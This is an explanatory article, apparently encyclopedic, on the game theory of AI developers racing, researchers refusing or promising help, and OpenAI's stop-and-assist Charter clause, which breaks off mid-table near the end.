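# Conditional refusal and promised help in the race to build advanced AI

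## The decision to start and the decision to help

Conditional refusal and promised help are two ways people who fear an AI disaster can try to influence those who build advanced AI. A researcher can turn down a job at an AI company, or threaten to. A company can announce that it will pause if its rivals do, or promise to help a competitor that gets close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Each move affects a particular project directly and also changes what other people expect. Someone thinking of founding an AI company will see the idea differently depending on whether the best safety researchers are likely to join.

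Analysis of such choices draws mostly on game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. The choices became a public matter in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI developer, over the risk of human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown in the days that followed. Coxon is a safety-minded actor, meaning a person, group or company that gives heavy weight to avoiding an AI disaster and has skills, money or standing that an AI project wants.

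### Who can withhold help

Researchers can withhold their labour, and the best are so scarce that competition has driven some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Curi (2026) in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*. This gives them a good deal of power over employers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies have backed a petition for pacing, which means keeping the growth of AI capabilities to a speed that safety work can match. But their power has limits. The day before Curi's article appeared, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which Curi reads as a signal about how much dissent the company will tolerate.

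Researchers can refuse to work for a developer and still do safety work. Liu (2026), in *一边警告AI失控一边继续训练*, reported that Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's AGI safety team in September 2026, turned down jobs at Anthropic and OpenAI, and joined METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Others have considered refusing collectively. Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, floated a strike of two weeks to a month by technical AI researchers everywhere. Abu Baker thinks that even a strike by safety staff alone would have considerable impact, because developers need alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what people intend) to make their systems more capable. If that is right, safety staff have more bargaining power than their job titles suggest, but their help can speed a project up as well as make it safer. Abu Baker adds that this bargaining power may not last, since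 AI is taking over more and more of the research.

Careful developers can lose labour too. A company has a strong reason not to pause if its best engineers would leave for a rival when it did. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* discusses this problem at length. Those engineers would be withholding their work from the cautious company and giving it to a less cautious one.

An AI project also needs money and computing power, and anyone who can offer these as a reward can also withhold them. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists governments, philanthropists, industry and consumers among those who could reward careful developers financially. It also suggests early access to the latest computing power as a reward specific to AI.

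Companies can slow their own work or put it at someone else's disposal. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) partly answers the question of how much one company can do alone. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, committed the company to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, whatever rivals did. He treated limits on the speed of progress separately, as something for companies in democratic countries to settle together. Some forms of that coordination are legally difficult and would need government support, and the last step he proposes also requires agreement with authoritarian governments.

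Governments can give or deny companies the legal room to restrain themselves. Governments may also be racing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose either to race towards superintelligence or to pause.

### Why racing developers take less care than they would like

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that a developer who ignores safety can build AGI more quickly and easily. A race also leaves less time for safety research and draws resources away from it.

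Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, explain how competition pushes companies to avoid this cost. Suppose several companies are building similar systems, and each would rather finish first than second, and second than third. If one cuts its spending on testing to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and the others' places get worse, which gives them a reason to cut too. Once they all have, their positions are roughly what they were before, but every company is building a more dangerous system. They could keep cutting until winning is worth almost nothing. Economists call this a collective action problem because all the companies would be better off if they all held back, but each does better by pressing on, given what it expects the others to do.

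Drug companies also gain from being early, but they do not usually race each other to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues attribute this to regulation, liability and customers, which together make companies in an established industry pay for most of the harm they do. They expect these checks to be weaker in AI. Buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and many of the people harmed would be neither buyers nor users. A company also cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so it may give too little weight to the risk of a very large disaster.

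To find out what would make restraint more attractive, Askell and colleagues reduce the problem to two companies, each of which either develops AI responsibly or does not. Take the first company's point of view, and let *p* be the chance it gives to the other being responsible. Its payoff is *a* if both are responsible, *b* if it alone is, *c* if only the other is, and *d* if neither is. It should then be responsible when

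*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Five things help to tip this inequality the right way:

- High trust: the company is more confident that the other will be responsible (a higher *p*).
- Shared upside: it expects more from a world in which both are responsible (a higher *a*).
- Low exposure: it loses less if its care goes unreciprocated (a higher *b*).
- Low advantage: it gains less by exploiting the other's care (a lower *c*).
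- Shared downside: it expects worse from a world in which both are careless (a lower *d*).

Some invented figures show how these interact. If *a* is 6, *b* is 0, *c* is 5 and *d* is 2, responsible development is worth 6*p* and careless development 3*p* + 2, so the company will be responsible only if it thinks the chance that its rival is responsible is above two-thirds. If its exposure is reduced by raising *b* to 1, the chance need only be above one-half. But if the prize for getting ahead is large enough to raise *c* to 8, careless development is worth more however much the company trusts its rival, and two companies that reason this way get 2 each when they could have had 6.

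The paper is conceptual, and Askell and colleagues call it "the beginning of a program of research" and acknowledge what they left out. Responsibility in their model is all or nothing, companies choose it deliberately, and each can see exactly what the other is doing. They assume at least a moderate advantage for whoever comes first, which may not exist in AI. They also treat companies as if profit were their only motive, which they do not believe, to study something close to a worst case. The model is probably too pessimistic in having companies meet only once, since real companies deal with each other repeatedly and can build trust or retaliate.

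Some evidence fits the theory. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released an impressive model in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI would bring forward some of its own releases (Fortune, 2025). Earlier releases leave less time for checking, though they are not necessarily less careful. A laboratory study, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), provides more direct evidence. Players who fell behind tended towards unsafe development even though they bore much of the risk themselves. That result comes from exploratory analyses of a stylised game, so it deserves only moderate weight. Rivals who share an interest in avoiding disaster can also restrain one another, which is the central possibility in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026).

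### A founder and a possible helper

All of this concerns companies that are already racing. Askell and colleagues leave to later work the question of how the number of developers changes the problem. But each developer is in the race because somebody decided to enter it, and another entrant can make the others less careful. The blog post *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* makes this complaint about OpenAI. It argues that Google's DeepMind had a comfortable lead before OpenAI arrived and could have stopped to check its work before doing anything very dangerous, but had less room to do so with a credible competitor close behind. The complaint holds even if the newcomer is as careful as the incumbent.

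The starting decision is the choice to found, fund or speed up an AI project before knowing who will help. It may depend partly on expected assistance, which is the founder's belief that safety-minded actors will help once the project is under way, even if they opposed it. A small example shows how that belief can matter. Its numbers are illustrative and in arbitrary units, and nobody has measured anything like them.

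A founder decides whether to start an AI project, and a group of safety-minded researchers then decides whether to help. The project has a 0.5 chance of turning out safe without the group's help and a 0.8 chance with it. The founder values a safe project at 100, a disaster at −100, and not starting at 10. The group values a safe project at −10, a disaster at −100, and no project at 0, so it would rather the founder didn't start.

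| What happens | Chance of safety | Founder's expected payoff | Group's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The founder does not start | no project | 10 | 0 |
| The founder starts, the group refuses | 0.5 | 0 | −55 |
| The founder starts, the group helps | 0.8 | 60 | −28 |

Each expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. For the group, helping gives 0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × (−100) = −28, and refusing gives 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × (−100) = −55.

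Suppose that before the founder decides, the group announces that it will never work on such a project. If the founder believes this, starting is worth 0 and staying out is worth 10, so the founder stays out and the group gets what it wanted. Game theorists check whether such an announcement is believable by backward induction, which means solving a game from its last move. Here the group moves last. By then the project exists, so the group can no longer have its favourite outcome. It helps, because helping is worth −28 to it and refusing is worth −55. A founder who can work this out compares 60 for starting with 10 for staying out, and starts.

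So the group's threat was not credible. A threat or promise is credible if its maker will want, or be bound, to carry it out when the time comes. The group sincerely preferred that there be no project, but its threat failed because carrying it out would by then have hurt the group and gained nothing.

The pair of plans "stay out" and "refuse if the founder starts" passes the ordinary test of stability, Nash equilibrium, because neither side can gain by changing its own plan alone. The founder would lose by starting if the group really would refuse, and the group loses nothing by planning a refusal it never has to carry out. But the group's plan fails a stricter test, subgame perfection, which the economist Reinhard Selten proposed in 1965. Under this test, each player's plan must still be the best one from every point in the game onwards, including points that the players do not expect to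 reach.

The group's eventual help is informally called "rolling over". The name sounds like an accusation of weakness, which is a little unfair, since helping cuts the chance of disaster from 0.5 to 0.2 and anyone who shared the group's values would want it to help at that point. But if the founder had expected the group to refuse, he or she would not have started the project, and there would have been no chance of it causing a disaster. The group ends up with −28 instead of 0, even though it makes no mistake at any stage.

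People in roughly this position exist. According to Bagiński and Buteau, many of those who join AI companies to make AI safer regard the race as unacceptably dangerous and would prefer a ban on AGI to the present course. The group in the example has the same order of preference, and its first choice is that there be no project. This does not establish that these people's willingness to help caused anyone to start a company, which is a harder claim to support.

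### When refusal deters

If *s* is the chance of safety that the founder expects, starting is worth 100*s* − 100(1 − *s*), or 200*s* − 100. This exceeds the 10 from not starting only when *s* is above 0.55. In the example, the chance of safety is 0.5 without the group's help and 0.8 with it, so refusal deters the founder because the threshold lies between the two. If the threshold were outside that range, the group's decision would not affect whether the project starts.

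A race could lower the threshold. If the founder expects a reckless rival to build the same technology anyway, not starting might be worth −20. The threshold would then fall to 0.4, and the founder would start with or without the group. Refusing would prevent nothing and would leave the group with −55 instead of −28. Coxon, as Liu reports, describes a somewhat similar situation at Anthropic, where people understand the risks well but believe that others will not behave responsibly and that they must therefore build the technology themselves. By contrast, a founder whose alternative was worth 70 would need a 0.85 chance of safety and would not start even with the group's help.

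The decision to start depends on the founder's own estimates. A founder who is too optimistic, and puts the chance of safety without help at 0.7, will go ahead despite a refusal that would have stopped a more sober one. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to deter by refusing, because the people most inclined to start dangerous projects are probably less cautious than most.

Belief in the threat matters just as much, and a founder need not be sure of help to start. If the founder puts the chance of help at *h*, the expected chance of safety is 0.5 + 0.3*h*, which exceeds 0.55 once *h* is above one-sixth. To keep this founder out, the group has to make refusal look at least five-sixths certain. A few well-known cases of opponents who later joined might raise the founder's estimate of *h* above one-sixth. The group needs a reason to refuse that will still hold after the project has begun.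 In the example, helping is better than refusing by 27 units, so a commitment device, such as a public pledge, would make the threat credible if the group lost more than 27 units by breaking it.

The example makes several simplifying assumptions. The founder cannot respond to expected help by taking less care, as in models of moral hazard, where people run more risk because someone else will reduce the harm. No one else is available to help in the group's place. There is also only one founder and one decision. A group that expected to face a series of founders might refuse the first, even if this left it worse off, so that the others would believe it. Finally, the example assumes that people reason backwards from the last move, which they don't always do. In the centipede game, two players take turns either claiming the larger share of a growing pot or passing it on. The first player should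 claim it immediately according to backward induction, but relatively few do in experiments.

There are four main views on what safety-minded people and companies should do. The first is to promise help to whichever careful project gets close to AGI first, as OpenAI did in 2018. The second is to refuse outright, which its critic Scott Alexander calls SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". The third, which Alexander wants to keep open as an option, is for careful companies to stay in front and use their lead for safety. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) argues against this plan. The fourth, which Irving (2026) defends in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, is to pause and to resume if rivals do not follow. Which is best depends on whether expected help encourages people to start, whether others can replace those who refuse, whether people keep their threats and promises, and whether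 rivals respond to restraint by holding back too.

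## Promising to help the leading project

A developer that falls behind in the race to AGI normally keeps racing, so the leader has to hurry. If the trailing developer has promised to stop and help instead, the leader loses a rival and can use some of its lead to work on safety without worrying that someone will overtake it. The leader also gains researchers and computing power that would otherwise have gone into beating it. If the promise covers only careful projects, every developer has a reason to be careful long before anyone knows who will come first.

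The best time to make such a promise is early, when a company doesn't yet know whether it will lead and may end up receiving help instead of giving it. The promise requires nothing of the company until a competitor is close to winning. At that point the company may have to give up a lot, especially if it is only slightly behind. A company far behind gives up less, but its promise also matters less, because it was putting little pressure on the leader.

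### What a merger does to a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) model this reasoning mathematically in *Racing to the precipice*. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will be safe if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins safely, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

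If the teams can see one another's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity between teams, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If it chose a higher level, the runner-up would do better to cut its own safety and overtake. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3, and the enmity is 0.8. The leader is 0.2 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75%. If the runner-up drops out to help, the leader is 0.6 ahead of the remaining team and raises its safety level to 0.75. The chance of disaster falls to 25%, even if the runner-up contributes nothing useful. The leader would have been no safer if the weakest team had dropped out instead, so in this model the promise that matters is the runner-up's.

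The number of teams matters more directly when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of 1/(*ne*), again up to 1. With three teams and full enmity, merging two of them cuts the chance of disaster from 67% to 50%, while halving the enmity among all three cuts it to 33%. A sincere promise to help may therefore reduce the risk even before anyone merges, since a company willing to help a rival win presumably doesn't regard the rival's victory as a disaster.

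Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumes that every team develops a working product and that the least restrained product can trigger a catastrophe for everyone. Armstrong and colleagues instead assume that only the winner's safety level matters. In Polborn's model, a team that is stricter than the least restrained one lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer. All the teams therefore settle on the same level of restraint, and the team that most wants to win sets that level.

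Polborn sets the cost of a catastrophe to each team at 1 and the value of winning at *π*. A further number, *α*, measures how strongly the contest favours the most powerful technology. In a numerical example with *N* teams, the risk of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is

1 / [1 + (*N*² / (*N* − 1)) × (1 + *π*/*N*) / (*απ*)].

The table compares the models, with *π* set to 0.1. The risk levels depend on invented inputs, so only the changes within each column mean much.

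| Teams in the race | Armstrong and colleagues, no information and full enmity | Polborn, *α* = 3 | Polborn, *α* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 67% | 6.1% | 39% |
| Two | 50% | 6.7% | 42% |
| One | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If there are only two teams, merging them ends the danger in both models, because a sole developer gains nothing by taking risks. If there are three, merging two of them helps a great deal in the older model but does slight harm in Polborn's. In Polborn's model, when a team has more rivals, being slightly less careful is less likely to decide who wins, but a catastrophe it causes would be just as bad for that team. Recklessness is therefore greatest with two competitors and falls as more enter.

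This result depends on *π* being no more than 1. A team with a *π* of exactly 1 would be indifferent between surviving without the prize and a coin toss between winning and catastrophe. Polborn thinks almost everyone would refuse that coin toss. But a single team that prefers the coin toss is enough to reverse the result, because the keenest team sets the risk for all.

For the same reason, it matters which teams merge. Suppose *α* is 3, two careful teams value winning at 0.1, and a more reckless third team values it at 0.3. The formula gives a risk of 15.4%. If the two careful teams merge, the risk rises to 16.4%. If the reckless team instead joins a careful one, which stays in charge, the risk falls to 6.7%. This is a problem for anyone hoping to reduce risk through promises of help, because careful companies are the most likely to make and keep them.

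Armstrong and colleagues' model fits better if the first AGI will settle everything, as they assume, and Polborn's fits better if several developers will have systems that could each cause a disaster. Polborn's model also has no leader who could use extra time, which is the main benefit the promise is meant to provide. The harm it predicts from a partial merger is small, which is a better reason to expect little from such a merger than to oppose one.

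### A merged project may go faster

Neither model allows for the possibility that a merger brings AGI sooner. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, considers this at length. It discusses a much bigger merger, in which all Western developers combine and probably work closely with the US government, but much of the reasoning still applies when one company joins another.

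Pooling computing power would probably speed up the combined project, though bureaucracy and a loss of innovation might slow it down. A longer lead over China might be useful because it would leave more time to pause later, when AI was passing human level and safety work was most valuable. But a project created to beat China might find it politically difficult to pause then. China might also respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal the Western project's models. Forethought can't tell whether the race with China would become more or less intense.

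Competition also has some safety benefits that a merger would remove. Rival companies have reasons to examine each other's systems and to publish safety research to look more responsible. Customers who can recognise a safer product can choose it. Forethought worries most that a single project would hold too much power, with no Western competitor able to expose its misconduct. Its best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good, but it is very uncertain.

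When one company out of several joins the leader, there is less reason to worry about power but no less reason to worry about speed, because the leader can use the added engineers and computing power to finish sooner. The helper could demand an agreed pace in return, or lend only safety researchers. Even safety researchers might speed up the leader if, as Abu Baker argues, developers need alignment research to make their systems more capable.

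### Helping only careful projects

A promise to help whoever is ahead gives nobody a reason to be careful. To see what a more selective promise would do, suppose the founder in the earlier example can now choose between a reckless start and a careful one. The reckless start is still worth 60 to the founder with help from the group of safety-minded researchers and 0 without it. A careful start costs the founder an extra 25 and has a 0.9 chance of safety with the group's help, so it is worth 200 × 0.9 − 100 − 25 = 55.

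If the group will help any project, the founder expects 60 from starting recklessly and 55 from starting carefully, and so starts recklessly. If the group will help only careful projects, the payoff from starting recklessly falls to 0, so the founder starts carefully. The promise works only because it includes a threat to refuse reckless projects. With a careful start, the group's expected payoff is 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−100) = −19, compared with −28 from helping the reckless project.

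That threat has the same weakness as the group's earlier threat to refuse everyone, since the group would still rather help once a reckless project exists. But it can work even if the founder thinks refusal is unlikely. If *h* is the chance that the group will help a reckless project, a reckless start is worth 60*h*, which is less than 55 as long as *h* is below eleven-twelfths. A one-in-ten chance of refusal is therefore enough to make the founder choose care, whereas keeping the founder out required a chance of at least five-sixths. So it seems much easier to influence how someone builds AI than whether they build it.

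The gap narrows as care takes more from the founder's payoff. If care took 50, a careful start would be worth 30, and the group would have to look more likely than not to refuse a reckless project. The promise can also backfire. A founder who expected no help and would have stayed out may now start carefully, which leaves the group with −19 instead of 0. Help with safety may also lead a project to take more risks, which is another reason to make that help conditional.

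### OpenAI's stop-and-assist promise

OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles, contains the best-known promise to help the leading project. Willison (2026), a programmer who has traced OpenAI's wording over the years, dates the Charter to April 2018. The newsletter Tech Brew reported in April 2026 that Amodei had argued for the clause while working at OpenAI and made it his top safety demand when Microsoft invested in the company in 2019. He now runs one of the rivals that might benefit from the clause.

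OpenAI says in its Charter that it worries the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for adequate precautions. It therefore promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. This promise fits OpenAI's mission, which it will consider fulfilled if its work helps others build safe and beneficial AGI, but fits less well with the Charter's principle that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities.

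The promise applies only to a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project, but the Charter defines neither term. The rest of the Charter suggests that a value-aligned project would share the benefits of AGI widely and avoid concentrating power. OpenAI could judge that most competitors fall short on one of these grounds, and so avoid helping without openly breaking its word. A rival that wanted to qualify would also struggle to find out how careful it needed to be, which weakens the incentive in the example.

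OpenAI suggests that a typical trigger for "comes close" might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", but it leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. Two years is early enough for help to affect how the rival builds its system. However, when progress is fast, several projects, possibly including OpenAI, may each have a better-than-even chance within two years. The test then shows that AGI is near without showing who is ahead. People could also disagree about what counts as AGI, which the Charter defines as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

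By March 2026 there was a public argument that the trigger had been met. It has to show that AGI is probably less than two years away and that a careful rival is ahead of OpenAI. The first claim has good support from OpenAI itself. Altman has said he expects the company to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and policy advocates who monitor OpenAI. But if he is right, OpenAI can say that no rival will get there first. The argument is a good reason to ask OpenAI how it applies the test, but a weaker reason to say the company has already broken its promise.

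The Charter also does not name anyone to decide whether a project qualifies, so in practice OpenAI decides whether its own promise applies. The rival has to agree to the terms of any assistance, but the clause does not let the rival or anyone else require OpenAI to begin talks.

### What became of the promise

OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 could have ended the promise. The company's main business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, and the original nonprofit kept partial control. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) notes that OpenAI's first proposal, in December 2024, did not mention carrying the Charter over. The attorneys general of California and Delaware insisted that the Charter carry over before they would agree not to object to the restructuring.

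The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires the new company to publish the Charter, which it describes as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. California can take disputes to court, and OpenAI can't end the agreement alone, so the promise has more legal backing than most company pledges. But the agreement doesn't separately require OpenAI to help a rival. It also doesn't list changing the Charter among the steps that need the nonprofit's written approval or advance notice to the attorney general.

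Not For Private Gain regards the Charter's survival as an important concession, but points out that the promise would legally bind OpenAI only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation, and it isn't. A rival that met every condition would probably have no way to claim the help. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours therefore goes too far when it says, introducing its podcast *OpenAI*, that the promise "remains binding".

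The restructuring also made it less clear who would decide whether to keep the promise. The company's board would presumably decide, but the nonprofit must approve any sale of material assets, which might include a large transfer to a rival. On safety and security issues, the company's board may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. There is a reasonable case that this rule would apply, since the promise appears in the Charter under "Long-term safety". However, Not For Private Gain says that OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a safety and security issue. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a model's release, but the memorandum gives it no explicit power to order assistance to a competitor. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the restructuring's first year, all but two of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sit on the company's board.

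OpenAI has adopted a newer statement of principles. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, sets out five principles but does not include the stop-and-assist promise. Altman instead expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is much weaker because it does not commit OpenAI to stop competing. Altman also promises to be open about when and why the company's principles change, but does not say whether the new principles replace the Charter. In June, OpenAI (2026) described its work as guided by the five principles. In November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards, but also praised commercial competition for driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power.

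The Charter still governs, because OpenAI's agreement with California names it and OpenAI has not withdrawn it. It was on the company's website, with the promise intact, in August 2026 and when Not For Private Gain checked in September. But the company now seems to use the April principles to explain what it does. Not For Private Gain found little public sign of how OpenAI regards the promise, and asked the company to say in its first annual report whether it is still committed and what it has done to prepare.

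## Refusing to take part

Abstention means refusing to join, fund, supply or assist a project, or leaving it. Unlike a promise to help the leading careful project, it doesn't require anyone to judge which projects are careful or how close each is to AGI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason to continue, and should ideally tell everyone else to stop too. This argument doesn't require certainty of disaster. Mowshowitz is unsure how hard alignment will be, but still thinks the burden of proof falls on those who continue.

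SURA, the usual name for the position, is its critic Alexander's label for several ideas he had seen other people defend. As Mowshowitz quotes him, it has three planks, all addressed to those who already take the alignment problem seriously:

- Companies should stop on their own, whether or not they expect the race to continue without them.
- Employees should quit, whether they work on capabilities or alignment, and even if they think their company is better than its competitors.
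- Countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress on their own, even if they expect others, such as China, to keep racing.

Alexander adds that supporters have "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway", which Irving considers a strawman of unilateral pauses. Someone could also accept one plank without another, for example by thinking that researchers should quit but not that the United States should stop while China continues.

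### Four reasons to refuse

Refusing to take part may deprive a project of talent or respectability, or it may inform the public. It may also be a moral duty whatever its effects. People often conflate these arguments, but they rest on different assumptions, and only the argument about talent can depend on a founder or company fearing the loss of help.

An engineer who would have made a company's models more capable slows the company down by staying away, provided nobody equally good takes the job. This works even if the company never learns of the refusal. But in the earlier example, safety researchers who withheld their help from an existing project only made things worse. Their refusal helps only if the fear of it keeps a founder from starting a project, or if their work would speed up the project so much that losing it is a net gain. Some safety work does speed up projects. Reinforcement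 learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, came partly out of alignment research and helped turn language models into products.

The argument from respectability, made by Ellen (2024) in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, is that looking serious about safety helps companies recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers. If so, a safety researcher who leaves hurts the company even if a replacement does the work equally well. But a company may not need people who worry about extinction to look careful. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind pointed out in 2025 that much of the ordinary work of making models follow instructions could pass for alignment research with policymakers, and that most of the people doing it wouldn't quit.

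Coxon's resignation is recent evidence that refusing can inform the public. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Sanders already favoured regulation, so his announcement is better evidence of attention than of changed minds. Resigning probably also makes a warning more believable, because sceptics suspect companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products seem powerful, and someone who has quit has less to gain from that. But staff who stay can be heard too. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon's warning while still working there.

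Some advocates want a whole company to close and announce that it couldn't make the technology safe. That would be a much stronger signal than one resignation, though outsiders might think the company was closing because it was losing money and using safety as an excuse.

*Contra Scott on SURA* makes one form of the moral argument by appealing to a version of the golden rule, under which people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Any company can believe that it is the responsible one, so a rule that lets the responsible company race lets every company race, including those that are wrong about themselves. This argument is still about effects, but they are the effects of everyone following a rule, so one company can't escape it by showing that its own departure would change nothing.

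*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) compares joining the race to a scenario in Mexico. Drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms to overthrow it first, planning to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. If the government disrupts the cartels' plot, Pace expects most people to want the citizens arrested too, rather than rewarded. The comparison is a good argument against treating a careful company as a hero, but it assumes a government strong enough to stop both groups. Alexander compares quitting to deserting the Ukrainian army, which assumes that the other side wins if the better one gives up. Much of their disagreement is about whether anyone can stop all the developers.

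Another of Pace's comparisons is closer to an employee's choice. A company that worked on AI safety decides to build a doomsday device because it considers its people more upstanding than the competition and slightly smarter about safety. Pace asks whether its staff should stay, or quit and condemn it as they would its competitor. Someone who thinks taking part is wrong in itself will quit even if staying would make the device a little safer.

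Oddly, this makes the moral objector the most effective at deterring a founder. The threat made by the researchers in the earlier example would be believable only if helping were at least 27 units worse for them than it already was. A moral objection can make it that much worse. Someone who felt strongly enough that taking part was wrong would refuse even after the project began, so a founder who knew this would have to plan without that person's help.

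### Doing safety research inside AI companies

Abstention is hardest to argue for when a researcher joins an AI company only to make its systems safer, but Ellen thinks even this does more harm than good. Engineers are making models more complex, and connecting them to more of the outside world, faster than safety researchers can invent ways to contain them. Tools for inspecting and aligning models also help companies build better products, and research into dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas for creating those capabilities. Employers can also reassign safety staff to work they didn't join to do. Ellen points to growing commercial pressure at all three leading companies, including Anthropic's pitch to investors that it would build a model ten times more capable.

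The first of these reasons is the most sweeping and the least certain, because it assumes that safety methods can't catch up. The others depend more on the job. They apply less to a researcher who tests models for dangerous behaviour and can publish the results than to one whose methods go straight into the next product.

Someone asked Ellen why it would be worse for a safety-minded person to take such a job than for anyone else to. Ellen replied that treating this as an individual decision is too limiting, and compared refusing to a protest, which works better when many people turn up. If 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending jobs at AI companies and explained why, a whole community would learn that it might need to restrict this work. The companies would also lose that community's endorsement. Ellen would rather see less talented, "sketchy-looking" people join, presumably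 because they would make the companies slower and less trusted.

Suppose a project needs 10 researchers and 100 people could do the work. If 90 refuse, the project can still fill every post. If 95 refuse, half the posts stay empty. So one refusal usually changes nothing, and a group large enough to make a big difference has to include nearly everyone who could do the job. People worried about extinction may be only a small part of that pool. The effects on reputation and public understanding don't have such a sharp threshold, and Ellen's claim is stronger for them than for the effect on talent.

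80,000 Hours disagreed. It said it lists such jobs because working at an AI company, even in a role unrelated to safety, can be the best career step for some of its readers. In its published advice, it argues that a leading but careful project could be a huge force for good, and that people who work at a successful company gain skills, connections and credentials. It also calls for "an enormous amount of care" before joining an organisation that might do great harm, and says the answer varies with the person and the role. Ellen objected that many applicants go straight from the job board to the company's own page without reading any of this. Ellen had earlier complained about particular listings, and 80,000 Hours removed one that seemed more focused on capabilities than it had at first.

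The reply defends individual careers but leaves the claim about collective refusal largely unanswered. Another participant defended joining on the grounds that people in an organisation come to share beliefs, so a company will probably take extinction more seriously if some of its staff keep warning about it. A worried engineer may be harder to dismiss than a member of the safety team, who is expected to worry. This only helps if the company listens, and the benefit would disappear if everyone who was worried followed Ellen's advice.

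### Staying and speaking out

Bagiński and Buteau proposed a compromise in 2025. They accept that some people will join AI companies to reduce the danger, but argue that any of them who would prefer a ban on AGI should say so publicly. They also want companies to allow this without retaliation, and the wider safety community to praise staff who speak out and doubt the motives of those who don't.

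Their main reason is common knowledge, which exists when everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. They compare this to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all try, and each settles for a rabbit if unsure of the others. Staff at every company might privately prefer a ban but keep racing because none of them knows how many others agree. One Anthropic researcher who works on capabilities responded with almost exactly this position, saying they would probably quit if large fractions of people at other companies felt the same way, but they didn't believe that was the case.

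The DeepMind safety researcher quoted earlier rejected the proposal because a ban seemed politically unachievable and a public statement would either go unnoticed or annoy senior colleagues whose decisions safety staff hoped to influence. The researcher would also have been "pretty shocked" if more than 50 employees across the companies made such a statement. An advocate of a ban answered that even 12 respected people inside one company could make it easier for others to voice the view, and that policymakers notice when the people closest to the technology never ask anyone to stop them. Others thought a pause would be more useful later, when there was better evidence of danger, and that calling for one too early would use up political support. Some didn't want a ban. One critic saw the proposed norm as a threat, and another feared it would eventually push people into statements more extreme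 than their real views.

Later events give some support to each side. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the July petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). When someone that senior has spoken publicly about the danger, it is hard to maintain that people who do so must lose their influence. But the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI, which is much less than a ban. The petition also describes the intense pressure on each company not to slow down alone, so it lends little support to unilateral stopping.

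### Is it really an arms race?

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, uses three simple two-player games to question an assumption behind most objections to abstention, that a developer who stops gives something up. In each game, a player who builds loses 1 unit. In an arms race, a player who builds alone takes the other's 10 units. In a "suicide race", if either player builds, everything is destroyed and both players lose 10 units. In the third game, if either player builds, there is a 50% chance that everything is destroyed, and if the players survive, the arms race rules apply.

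| Game | Build, rival builds | Hold back, rival builds | Build, rival holds back | Hold back, rival holds back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
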